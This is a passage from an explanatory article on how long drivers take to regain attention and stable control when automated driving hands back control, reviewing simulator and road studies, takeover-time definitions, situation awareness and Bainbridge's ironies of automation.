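# How long people take to regain attention and control when automation hands back

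## What happens when automation hands control back?

Many automated systems can drive a car, fly an aircraft or run a chemical plant only within limits, and a person must take over when the system reaches one. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, call this a takeover or a control transition. The person may have spent the preceding minutes doing something else. Most measurements of takeovers come from driving, partly because some cars now let drivers look away from the road for a while, and partly because handbacks are easy to stage and time in a driving simulator.

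### A handback at roadworks

Take a driver who is reading on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway at 68 mph, in the left-hand lane, in light traffic. There are roadworks ahead, and the system cannot handle roadworks. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment with almost exactly this situation, in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, with usable data from 87 people. (The phone users in it watched a film or played Tetris, and the readers had paper magazines, so the phone reader here is a slight composite.)

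First, the car reaches the edge of the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain types of road, a range of speeds and decent weather. The driver does not see this happen. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) call this point the system boundary in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, their review of 100 articles.

The takeover request then signals the person to take control. In the simulators, it was a beep and a written instruction on a screen, given about 100 metres, or three to four seconds' driving, before the first roadworks sign. More warning signs followed. About 20 seconds after the request, or some 600 metres at 68 mph, an overhead gantry showed a compulsory 50 mph limit and the surrounding traffic began to slow.

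Drivers asked to take over from automation do not necessarily look at the road first. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn found that for 72% of requests drivers looked first at the instrument cluster, the panel of dials behind the wheel. They then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, and switched the automation off. The thirty participants each received four requests on public roads, after five or six minutes of automated driving in which they could do as they liked. For 38% of the requests, they were already looking at the road. The order and timing of the steps varied from person to person, but everyone had switched the automation off within ten seconds.

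Drivers often have to put something down before they can take the wheel. In the Department for Transport experiment, people doing a puzzle had both a book and a pen to put down, and some took the time to put the lid back on the pen. Drivers using phones tended instead to take the wheel without ending what they were doing. At UCL, only 12% of those playing Tetris on a handheld phone stopped completely and put it away, and only 16% of those watching a film on a mounted phone stopped the film, whereas 90% of magazine readers put the magazine down. Many of the Tetris players could not switch the game off, and it kept playing music from the passenger seat while they drove.

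At Loughborough, 83% of the Tetris players did stop playing. The sample was small (24 people), but the procedure may explain part of the difference from UCL. Loughborough drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before they got control, which gave them a reason to put the phone down first. At UCL, drivers could take control by pressing a pedal or turning the wheel more than five degrees.

After the first input, the driver slows for the 50 limit and holds the lane, but may not drive as steadily as other drivers until well after the takeover looks complete to an observer.

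### When does the clock stop?

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the automation can no longer handle the situation. It depends on distance and speed, so 600 metres of warning gives a driver 20 seconds at 68 mph and about 36 seconds at 37 mph. If nobody takes over, the car has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. United Nations rules for one type of system give the driver at least ten seconds before the manoeuvre begins.

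Researchers agree on when takeover time starts, at least when there is a request, but not on when it ends. The international standard, ISO 21959, ends it at "the start of manual driving". Liang and colleagues found that people interpret this phrase in two ways. Some researchers stop measuring at the first visible sign of physical readiness, such as a hand back on the wheel. Others wait for the driver's first deliberate input, which in practice they detect when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal is pressed past 10% of its travel.

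Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input because the time people take to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes between situations, and looks more like a reflex than a decision. This seems right for studying the driver's thinking, since a delay that barely varies can't reveal much about any particular case. But a threshold is an imperfect measure of intention, because a startled driver can turn the wheel by two degrees without having decided anything.

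Some experiments fit neither reading well. In a "Wizard of Oz" study by Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2021), a hidden human did the work of the automation, and drivers had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to take control. Pressing them is a deliberate act, but it doesn't steer or brake the car. At Loughborough, researchers stopped timing at a spoken phrase. Two published takeover times may therefore differ simply because the experimenters timed different events.

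### Situation awareness and the loop

None of these events shows that the driver understands the road. Pipkorn (2022), in *Driver visual attention before and after take-over requests during automated driving*, concluded that drivers may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a possible threat. Such drivers lack situation awareness. The most widely cited account of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley put forward in 1988, has three levels.

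Perception is noticing what is there, such as the roadworks sign, a van in the next lane and a lorry in the mirror. Comprehension is understanding what it means, for instance that the sign is the reason for the takeover request and that the brake lights ahead belong to traffic slowing for the new limit. Projection is anticipating what will happen next, for instance that the lorry will close up fast if the driver brakes hard and that the van may move over before its lane ends.

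Projection depends on the other two levels, and the driver has to keep repeating all three because the traffic moves and the driver's own actions change it. The levels also explain why a fast response can be a bad one. According to the Department for Transport report, people can take in the gist of a scene in less than a second. A driver could seize the wheel and brake in about that time, but may need longer to know whether braking will avoid an accident or cause one.

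Researchers describe a person who has lost track of the situation as "out of the loop". The phrase probably comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of sensing a system's state, acting on it and sensing the result. Experiments from the late 1970s onwards found that pilots who had not been flying manually were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft responded, and recovered less well. For a long time, though, researchers used the phrase loosely, some to mean that a person's hands were off the controls and others to mean that their mind was wandering.

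In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) tried to settle what "out of the loop" means through a working group of academics and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan. They define a driver who controls the car and monitors the situation as in the loop, and one who monitors without controlling as on the loop. A driver who does neither is out of the loop, as is one who controls the car without monitoring the situation. A driver who has taken the wheel but is still thinking about a Tetris game is therefore out of the loop, even though every measurement of takeover time has ended by then. Merat and colleagues add that these states are regions on a continuum, so a driver can be partly back in the loop.

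They also treat driving as several nested loops. In the innermost loop, the driver corrects steering and speed from moment to moment. The second loop is planning manoeuvres such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes, and the third is choosing a route. A first deliberate input puts the driver back in the innermost loop. Getting through roadworks in traffic also requires the second loop, where there is more to know and events unfold more slowly.

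### Level 2 and Level 3

Whether drivers may stop watching the road depends on the system. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for takeovers. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away, but it must detect its own limits and alert the driver in time to take over.

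The phone reader at the roadworks is in a Level 3 car and is doing nothing wrong. British policy no longer uses the numbered levels, but it keeps the idea in the legal role of "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who has no duty to watch the road while the vehicle drives itself and who becomes the driver again on a takeover request. Experimenters sometimes create this state deliberately. In the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, participants played Tetris so that they would take their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel.

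Reading in a Level 2 car would be misuse, and the car might not issue a takeover request to end it. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) point out that the official levels describe what drivers ought to be doing. They propose classifying a drive by what the person and the automation are doing at a given moment, so two people using the same technology can be in different states. This is useful because a Level 2 driver who has stopped watching is as far out of the loop as a Level 3 driver reading a magazine.

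### Bainbridge's ironies

This problem arose in factories and cockpits before it arose in cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about process plants, where operators had gone from running the equipment to monitoring the computers that ran it. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of the work as possible and leave them whatever the designer can't see how to automate. Operators must then handle the abnormal and difficult cases without the routine work that would have given them practice.

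Manual skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. The operator takes over when something is wrong with the plant and the job needs more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had learned by running them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

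Her remaining point applies most directly to the driver with the phone. Operators at the controls keep in mind their own conclusions about what the process is about to do and what they will do next, which are more useful than a set of readings. These conclusions take time to form. She noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act immediately after a period of automatic control has not had that time and acts on very little information.

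Bainbridge offered the quarter of an hour as an observation about working practice, without measurements. A chemical plant also has far more to keep track of than a stretch of motorway, so the figure does not carry over to cars. The general argument has more support. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments which found that side effects, such as poor performance when the automation fails, grew with the degree of automation. Drivers who rarely drive by hand might lose skill over months or years, but their knowledge of the surrounding traffic goes out of date in the time it takes to read a page.

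In *Take over!*, an early simulator study, Gold, Damböck and colleagues asked when a system must call the driver's attention back to the road. Drivers can get a hand to the wheel in about two seconds, but some estimates of the time they need to understand the traffic are 20 seconds or more, and one estimate for regaining stable control is about 40. The longer times may arise because attention is slow to move from one demanding task to another. Or attention may move almost at once, and the driver may spend most of the time working out what is happening on the road. A sharper alarm might help if attention is slow, but it would do little for a driver who is already looking at the road and does not yet know what is on it.

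## How quickly do drivers respond to a takeover request?

In experiments, drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request. This figure comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Some studies tested drivers in several conditions, so the figure is an average of 520 mean takeover times, one for each condition. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

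Takeover times vary widely because the tasks differed. In one experiment, people only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took control after about 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues counted both as takeovers because they measured takeover time from the request or critical event to the first braking, steering or button press.

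Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and five used a real car. Zhang and colleagues gave every mean the same weight so that a few studies with more than 100 participants would not outweigh the many with about 20.

### Three ways of looking for causes

An average over such different experiments can't explain why some drivers respond faster than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore analysed the data in three ways.

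They first compared conditions within single experiments. If an experiment tests drivers with and without a phone in the hand, the difference between the two mean takeover times shows how much the phone delays drivers, and averaging that difference over several experiments gives a steadier estimate. Because the rest of the experiment stays the same, the comparison supports a causal claim. But each comparison used only 4 to 17 studies.

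They also looked across all 520 mean takeover times for features associated with longer or shorter times. This uses far more data, but the results also reflect differences in how the experiments were designed. For example, takeover times averaged 2.80 seconds when the request included a sound and 2.33 seconds when it did not. Sounds are unlikely to slow people down. Experimenters used them more often at Level 3 and above, where drivers were more often busy with something else.

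To separate these effects, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the influence of many features at once and allows takeover times to be generally shorter or longer in each study for reasons specific to that study. The model works with the logarithm of takeover time, so each feature multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. It predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is watching a fixed screen, hears the request and has less than eight seconds to avoid a crash, with no other traffic to consider. If the driver is holding the screen instead, the model multiplies this time by 1.26, which gives 2.71 seconds.

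### What makes drivers faster or slower

The table sets the differences that Zhang and colleagues found within experiments beside those that follow from their model.

| Change in conditions | Within experiments | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low urgency instead of high) |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
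| Sound instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41 s* | −0.35 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s* | not included |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s | not included |
| A request the driver can anticipate | −0.54 s* | not included |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |

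*Average from five or fewer studies. For sound and vibration, the model compares requests that have the feature with requests that lack it.

Holding a phone or tablet delays a driver's response far more than looking at a fixed screen does. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from putting the device down and moving the arm back to the wheel. Zhang and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which changing arm posture took longer than perceiving and processing the request. A driver holding a book can therefore respond a second later even if they shift attention quickly. The model's estimate of the handheld delay is less than half the within-experiment estimate, so the size of the delay is uncertain, but both estimates are larger than the delay from a hands-free visual task.

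The evidence on types of alert is weaker than the figure of 1.41 seconds suggests, because it comes from a handful of studies and the model gives a much smaller effect. It is plausible that drivers respond faster to a request they can hear or feel, since a driver who is reading can miss an icon. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), by Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 40 people in a simulator were alerted by a sound and an icon on the central console, and half reported never seeing the icon. Further refinements to the alert seem to help little. In Zhang and colleagues' data, alerts that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, though they might still help drivers choose the right response.

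Practice has a large effect on response time, and drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so the average of 2.72 seconds includes many responses from people who had just practiced. A driver on the road might go weeks between requests and would probably be slower than that average.

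Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. This is surprising because older people have slower reactions. One possible explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait. If so, takeover time partly measures how soon people choose to act.

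### Inside a single response

The three seconds or so consist of several steps, which Gold and colleagues timed separately in a 2013 experiment. Their 32 participants, all BMW employees, worked on a visual search task while a simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h. Half used a handheld tablet and half used a screen in the centre console, which made no significant difference to the results. The experimenters had told all the participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon appeared as the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal an accident in their lane. One group had five seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and the other had seven.

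Drivers looked away from the task after about half a second, put their hands on the wheel after about a second and a half, and first looked in the side mirror after about three seconds. In the five-second group, the first deliberate braking came after 2.06 seconds on average and the first deliberate steering after 2.27 seconds. In the seven-second group, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. Gold and colleagues set thresholds for steering and braking to exclude small movements that only steady the car, and many later researchers adopted them.

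The mirror matters because the drivers' way out was the middle lane. Judging by these averages, many drivers must have started to brake or steer at about the time they first checked whether that lane was free, or earlier. Only a minority looked over their shoulder. The lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have led to a collision.

Another 13 employees drove the same stretch by hand, with no warning tone, and reacted to the accident in about half the time. The drivers taking over from automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard, and in the five-second group a few came to a full stop unnecessarily or veered onto the hard shoulder. The groups were small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second condition, but the differences were large.

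How quickly drivers look up and how quickly they take deliberate control may also depend on different factors. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) recorded 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to avoid a collision. They first tried to predict each driver's response times from age, experience and driving style. Adding measures of situation awareness, such as how alert drivers felt beforehand and how often they glanced at the road, reduced the prediction error by 9 to 10% for the time to press a button and the time to look at the road, but by only about 6% for the time to the first deliberate input.

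"Spare capacity", a driver's ability to handle the situation minus what the situation demands, helped more with the deliberate input, reducing the error by about 12%. Drivers with little spare capacity took longer. But drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover, so some may have rated themselves low because they had just been slow. The result fits the idea that an alert can bring a driver's eyes back quickly while deciding what to do takes additional time, but it does not prove it.

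### Drivers with more time use more of it

Takeover time depends most on how much time the driver has. Zhang and colleagues rated a situation as highly urgent if a collision was 8 seconds away or less, or if the experimenters had told people to react as fast as possible. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in these situations, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency (typically 8 to 15 seconds available), and 3.95 seconds at low urgency (at least 15 seconds available, or no collision expected). Of the 492 means they could classify, 295 came from highly urgent situations, so the overall average of 2.72 seconds mostly reflects those.

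Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handbacks in which nothing was wrong. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 26 people aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph in a simulator under normal motorway conditions, with and without another task to do. Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond, and their responses were slower and more variable when they had another task.

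The 25.7-second response is weak evidence that recovery takes tens of seconds. It was the slowest in the experiment, and the driver had no reason to hurry. Requests came so often that nobody can have had their attention off the road for long, so the driver was more likely to be finishing something than struggling to get back to driving. Typical responses were much closer to those in emergencies. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the median difference between unhurried and hurried takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

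In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues estimated that, for time budgets from 3 to 30 seconds, each extra second of budget added about 0.27 seconds to the mean takeover time. At that rate, a driver with 20 more seconds available would take about five seconds longer. The researchers note a very similar pattern among drivers who have been in manual control all along and are about to run into the vehicle ahead. These drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to respond for each extra second available, so at least some of the delay after a takeover request is not caused by having let the automation drive.

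The line is only a rough guide. In one recent experiment listed in Liang and colleagues' 2026 review, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second time budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a fifteen-second budget. In another, drivers took 1.75 seconds when they had four seconds and 1.79 seconds when they had seven.

Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to, a distinction that Zhang and colleagues borrow from research on braking in ordinary driving. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls. The people in the Department for Transport's experiment who put the lid back on the pen had about 20 seconds before the speed limit changed. They chose to use that time and could presumably have moved faster.

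A short takeover time in an emergency shows how soon drivers can act when they must, even if they do not yet know enough to act well. Urgency removes mirror checks as well as unnecessary delay, as Gold and colleagues found when they gave drivers five seconds instead of seven. Drivers given seven seconds used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before their first deliberate input and the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre itself.

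### Why test drivers in California were faster

The records of companies testing automated cars on Californian roads give a much lower average. These companies have to report every disengagement, when the automation stops driving and a person takes over. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), early versions of the reports also had to state how long the person took to resume control. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed the testing data from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues count 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers in that analysis and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. That is near the bottom of the range of the manufacturers' means, which ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so most of the takeovers must have come from the faster manufacturers.

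The test drivers responded faster partly because they were watching the road. Favaro and colleagues explain that Californian rules required drivers to monitor their surroundings at all times and be able to take over immediately. Such drivers have nothing to put down and already know what the traffic is doing. Drivers of Level 2 cars also have to watch the road, and they too were faster in Zhang and colleagues' data, averaging 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above.

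Test drivers also expect the automation to fail and have seen it fail before. In the simulator comparisons, practice shortened response times by about a second, and being able to anticipate the request shortened them by about half a second. These effects may overlap, but together they could account for much of the gap between 2.72 and 1.14 seconds.

The records may also include drivers who had decided to take over before the technology disengaged. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* notes that disengagement reports include cases in which the driver took control because they suspected a problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers started 86% of the disengagements that companies reported for 2022 and 2023, some of them out of caution. Drivers who have already decided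 to act when timing starts will appear extraordinarily quick. It is hard to know how many of the 1,143 cases this affects, because Favarò and colleagues set out to time responses after the technology had disengaged, and the 86% comes from later years.

Driving a real car may account for some of the difference too. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may respond more slowly. Favaro and colleagues list an experiment in which drivers with no other task took 4.56 seconds in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla, measured to the end of the action instead of its start. Still, Pipkorn's participants, who were also on public roads but could do as they liked beforehand, took up to ten seconds to switch the automation off.

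The Californian average is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a practised, attentive person can take control, but not to how fast someone who has been reading will respond.

### The drivers an average leaves out

Average takeover times have changed little in more recent work. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles in 2026 and still rely on the figure of 2.72 seconds. The 28 examples they give from three experiments have means between 1.88 and 4.33 seconds. They emphasize how much people and situations vary. They identify 23 factors that influence takeover time, many of them linked to one another, and find no agreement on a single takeover time that applies everywhere.

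This variation matters because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow responses that pulls the mean above the median, the time by which half the drivers have responded. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher.

The spread of takeover times also grows with the mean. Zhang and colleagues compared 397 pairs of means and standard deviations (a measure of spread) and found a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. McDonald and colleagues describe the pattern as proportional, so doubling the average takeover time also roughly doubles the spread. A change that adds one second to the typical driver's takeover time may therefore add several seconds for the slowest drivers.

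Some drivers can take much longer than average to respond. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, a group of older drivers were reading when the request came, in light traffic and without urgency. They took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, about one driver in twenty would take longer than 7.8 seconds, and one in a hundred longer than 10.3. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, but a system that allowed only the average time would leave a large share of these drivers still reaching for the wheel. Drivers also need time to use the controls after reaching them.

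Even these calculations leave out the worst cases, because some participants never respond to the request and so have no takeover time to include in the mean. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how likely a crash is, because accidents may result from extremely rare delays, such as when the driver has fallen asleep.

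## How long until drivers understand the traffic and steer steadily?

Drivers usually take control about three seconds after a takeover request, but they can do so without knowing what the other cars are doing. Researchers therefore measure separately when a driver understands the traffic and when the car is moving steadily again. For understanding, they check what drivers know, or where they look, after a given number of seconds. For control, they record how much the car wanders in its lane after the handback and note when the wandering levels off. Estimates range from about five seconds to about forty, largely because experimenters defined recovery differently.

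### Rebuilding a traffic scene from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat, with views in the mirrors. Each person watched 24 clips in random order, each lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The participant's simulated car drove in the middle lane at 28 metres per second (about 63 mph), with four or six other cars around it. After each clip, participants recreated its final moment by placing cars on a plan of the road and marking each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

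People understood some aspects of the traffic much sooner than others. Errors about which lane a car was in fell as clips lengthened from one to three seconds, then stayed level. The number of cars people placed stopped getting more accurate at about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions at about 12. Judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip, so the experiment can't show when that improvement ends.

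Lu and colleagues attribute this order to how people perceive speed, since a driver has to find a car before watching how its position changes. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Early in a clip, people divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. From about seven seconds onwards, they looked mainly at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often.

The 20-second result depends partly on the small speed differences between cars. The other cars drove at most 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h) faster or slower than the participant's car, and some differed by only half that. A car that is 1.25 metres per second faster gains less than four metres in three seconds, which is hard to see from a distance. In a later experiment, two of the same researchers used differences of 20 km/h, which they considered representative of real roads. A driver might well notice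 a car closing at that speed long before 20 seconds have passed.

Other features of the experiment probably made the times too short. The participants came from an engineering university, and engineering students tend to have good spatial skills. They had no other task to stop, they knew what they would have to recall, and none of the cars braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues accept that real drivers may need longer. But participants had to reproduce every car in the scene, and a driver can often ignore the ones behind.

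In the main experiment, people who felt they had had enough time were also not reliably more accurate than those who felt rushed. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key when they thought they had seen enough to take over safely, generally after about 12 seconds of viewing. That figure reflects their confidence, which the main experiment suggests may not match their accuracy.

Drivers may not need to understand the whole traffic scene to respond correctly. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, showed 32 people similar clips, but in some of them the car ahead braked to a standstill. After each clip, people first chose whether to steer left, steer right, only brake or leave the automation in control, and then rebuilt the scene. The accuracy of the rebuilt scene had only a low to moderate correlation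 with choosing correctly.

The stopped car made little difference to how well people rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips. There they did worse, presumably because the danger ahead kept them from looking in the rear-view mirror. These results suggest that people need 7 to 20 seconds to form a general picture of the traffic. A driver who has to avoid one stopped car mostly needs to know whether the next lane is free, and may find that out sooner.

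### Looking for hazards that have not yet appeared

Another way to test understanding is to see whether drivers look at latent hazards, the places where danger might come from. A typical one is a parked van that could hide a pedestrian.

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave people in a simulator a task inside the car for more than a minute and told them not to look at the road. The drivers then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. In a fifth condition, people drove by hand throughout. Eye-tracking showed that the manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, people needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when driving by hand.

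This is stronger evidence than the video clips provide, because the drivers really had stopped watching the road and the manual condition shows what full recovery would look like. It also measures something good drivers do all the time, rather than the ability to draw a plan of the traffic, which drivers don't need on a motorway.

A second simulator experiment had a similar result. Fifty people played a game on a tablet during an automated drive of about 45 minutes that took them past eight latent hazards. The group that received each takeover request four seconds before they had to resume driving looked at 29% of the hazards on average, while the group that received it six seconds before looked at 47%.

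Two extra seconds therefore made a large difference, but even the six-second group failed to look at more than half of the hazards. These drivers might have missed many of them even without automation, but the study had no group that drove by hand throughout for comparison. None of the hazards turned into an emergency, so the percentages are not crash rates.

### Avoiding an obstacle in plain view

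Drivers need less time when the danger is visible and the response is simple. In an experiment at Stanford University, a simulated car drove itself at 45 mph, announced "Emergency, automation off" and gave up control at once. The car was then two, five or eight seconds from a curve with one lane closed. Nine people took part in each condition.

Everyone who had five or eight seconds to take over succeeded. Of the nine people with two seconds, three failed: one drove off the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. The two-second group also steered much less steadily.

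Five seconds is optimistic for someone who has been reading, because these drivers had no other task and most had been watching the road. The Department for Transport's review of earlier work cites a later experiment in which people who were busy with something like a tablet game typically needed five to eight seconds to regain control.

Participants felt more comfortable with eight seconds' warning than with five, but they drove no better. Some of those given eight seconds wondered why the car had handed back control, because the warning came before they could see the roadworks.

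### Forty seconds to steady steering

The longest of the common estimates comes from Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*. They analysed data from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway with gentle curves. On one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes and left the driver in control for a minute. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. For each five-second interval in the first minute of manual driving, the researchers measured where drivers looked, how many small steering corrections they made and how much the car's position in the lane varied.

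For the first ten seconds, drivers made few corrections and the car barely wandered. Merat and colleagues interpret this as a delay before drivers properly resumed control, rather than as good driving. Wandering and corrections rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds and levelled off at about 35 to 40 seconds. When the car handed back control because drivers were looking away, their gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. The researchers concluded that drivers need around 40 seconds to regain adequate and stable control.

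The experiment is better evidence that steering was "stable" than that it was "adequate", because it had no comparison with people who had driven by hand throughout. Even in the one of the three drives called the baseline, the car drove itself almost the whole time. People driving by hand also make corrections and drift a little, so we can't tell how abnormal the steering was after 15 or 30 seconds.

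The 40-second figure is also approximate. Merat and colleagues read it from where the graphs flattened out, and the degrees of freedom in their test of lane position imply that only 20 drivers had complete data. They do not report how many drivers left their lane or nearly hit something.

### A second attempt to find the settling point

Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, used a statistical method to try to find when driving settled after a handover. In a simulator, 38 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself. Digits appeared one at a time on a phone, and drivers said the current digit in the easy version, the previous one in the medium version and the one before that in the hard version. The car then counted down ten seconds and handed over control.

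The researchers averaged each measurement second by second over the next minute. A straight line fits a measurement well while it is still recovering, because it moves steadily in one direction, and less well once it levels off. The researchers took the moment of best fit as the settling point. The table gives their results for the motorway drives, in seconds after the countdown ended.

| Measurement | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
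|---|---|---|---|
| Average position in the lane | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Variation in lane position | under 5 | under 5 | 10 |
| Heart rate | 23 | 18 | 16 |

Steering took longer to settle after a harder task, but heart rate settled sooner. In the town drives, heart rate took 15 to 36 seconds to settle, with no consistent relation to difficulty. Across all the drives, heart rate settled after 20 seconds and the variation between heartbeats after 23. These times show how long the body takes to adjust to driving again, but they are poor evidence of when drivers understand the traffic, since a driver with a steady pulse may still not have noticed a lorry in the next lane.

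The 22 seconds for lane position is based on a small difference: drivers who had done the hard task kept about three centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than those who had done the easy one. Melnicuk and colleagues point out that this is less than the usual offset in daytime driving, and they do not consider it critical to safety. They also left the first ten seconds out of the calculation to exclude the jolt of drivers gripping the wheel, so their method could hardly have produced a very short time.

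Variation in lane position matters more, because a car that swings from side to side may cross the line. It settled within ten seconds even after the hard task, but at 0.3 to 0.5 metres, after a peak of nearly 0.8. Melnicuk and colleagues cite 0.2 to 0.3 metres as the upper limit in normal driving. This extra variation might have been an effect of the automation that lasted beyond the minute, or the simulator might have been hard to steer. A manual drive by the same people would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one. Speed and the distance to the car in front had not settled by the end of the minute.

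The same limit applies to the 40-second estimate. Over the first minute of manual driving, the variation in lane position for Merat and colleagues' drivers averaged 0.27 metres after a scheduled handback, which is within the normal range, and 0.51 metres when the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away. Individual drivers in the latter condition differed enormously, so a few of them probably account for much of the higher average. Many of the others may have steered slightly untidily for those 40 seconds without putting anyone in great danger.

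### What unsteady steering shows

The results for the memory task support the idea that unsteady steering is a sign that the driver's mind is still on something else, but an experiment by Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, does not. They gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of a handback, and the drivers could not take over early. On half of the drives, the drivers played an engaging game on a tablet beforehand.

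Over the following minute, drivers controlled their speed better and seemed more aware of the situation when they had received 50 seconds' notice or had not been playing. But they stayed in their lane less steadily for the first ten seconds when they had not been playing, which is the opposite of what lingering distraction should cause. The sample was small, so the result may not hold up, but it casts doubt on whether steering and understanding recover together. Some of the unsteadiness may come from getting used to the feel of the wheel again.

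Pampel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which four seconds' notice was enough for adequate basic control of the car, but drivers approaching a closed lane timed their lane changes better with eight seconds. Keeping the car between the lines is a well-practised skill that needs little conscious thought, which may be why it came back sooner.

Steering measurements are a poor measure of how many drivers were in danger. An extra 20 centimetres of wandering is harmless on an empty road but could be serious beside a lorry. In the Stanford experiment, which did count failures, all three occurred in the two-second group. With only nine people in each group and one kind of obstacle, the experiment can't show that five seconds is safe in general. But its results are a reason not to treat 40 seconds as the time during which a typical driver is about to crash.

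### Phones, mirrors and the ten-second limit

The Department for Transport experiment recorded several aspects of recovery in the same people. Researchers told them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and gave them up to 30 seconds. Nobody told them about the ten seconds in the United Nations rules.

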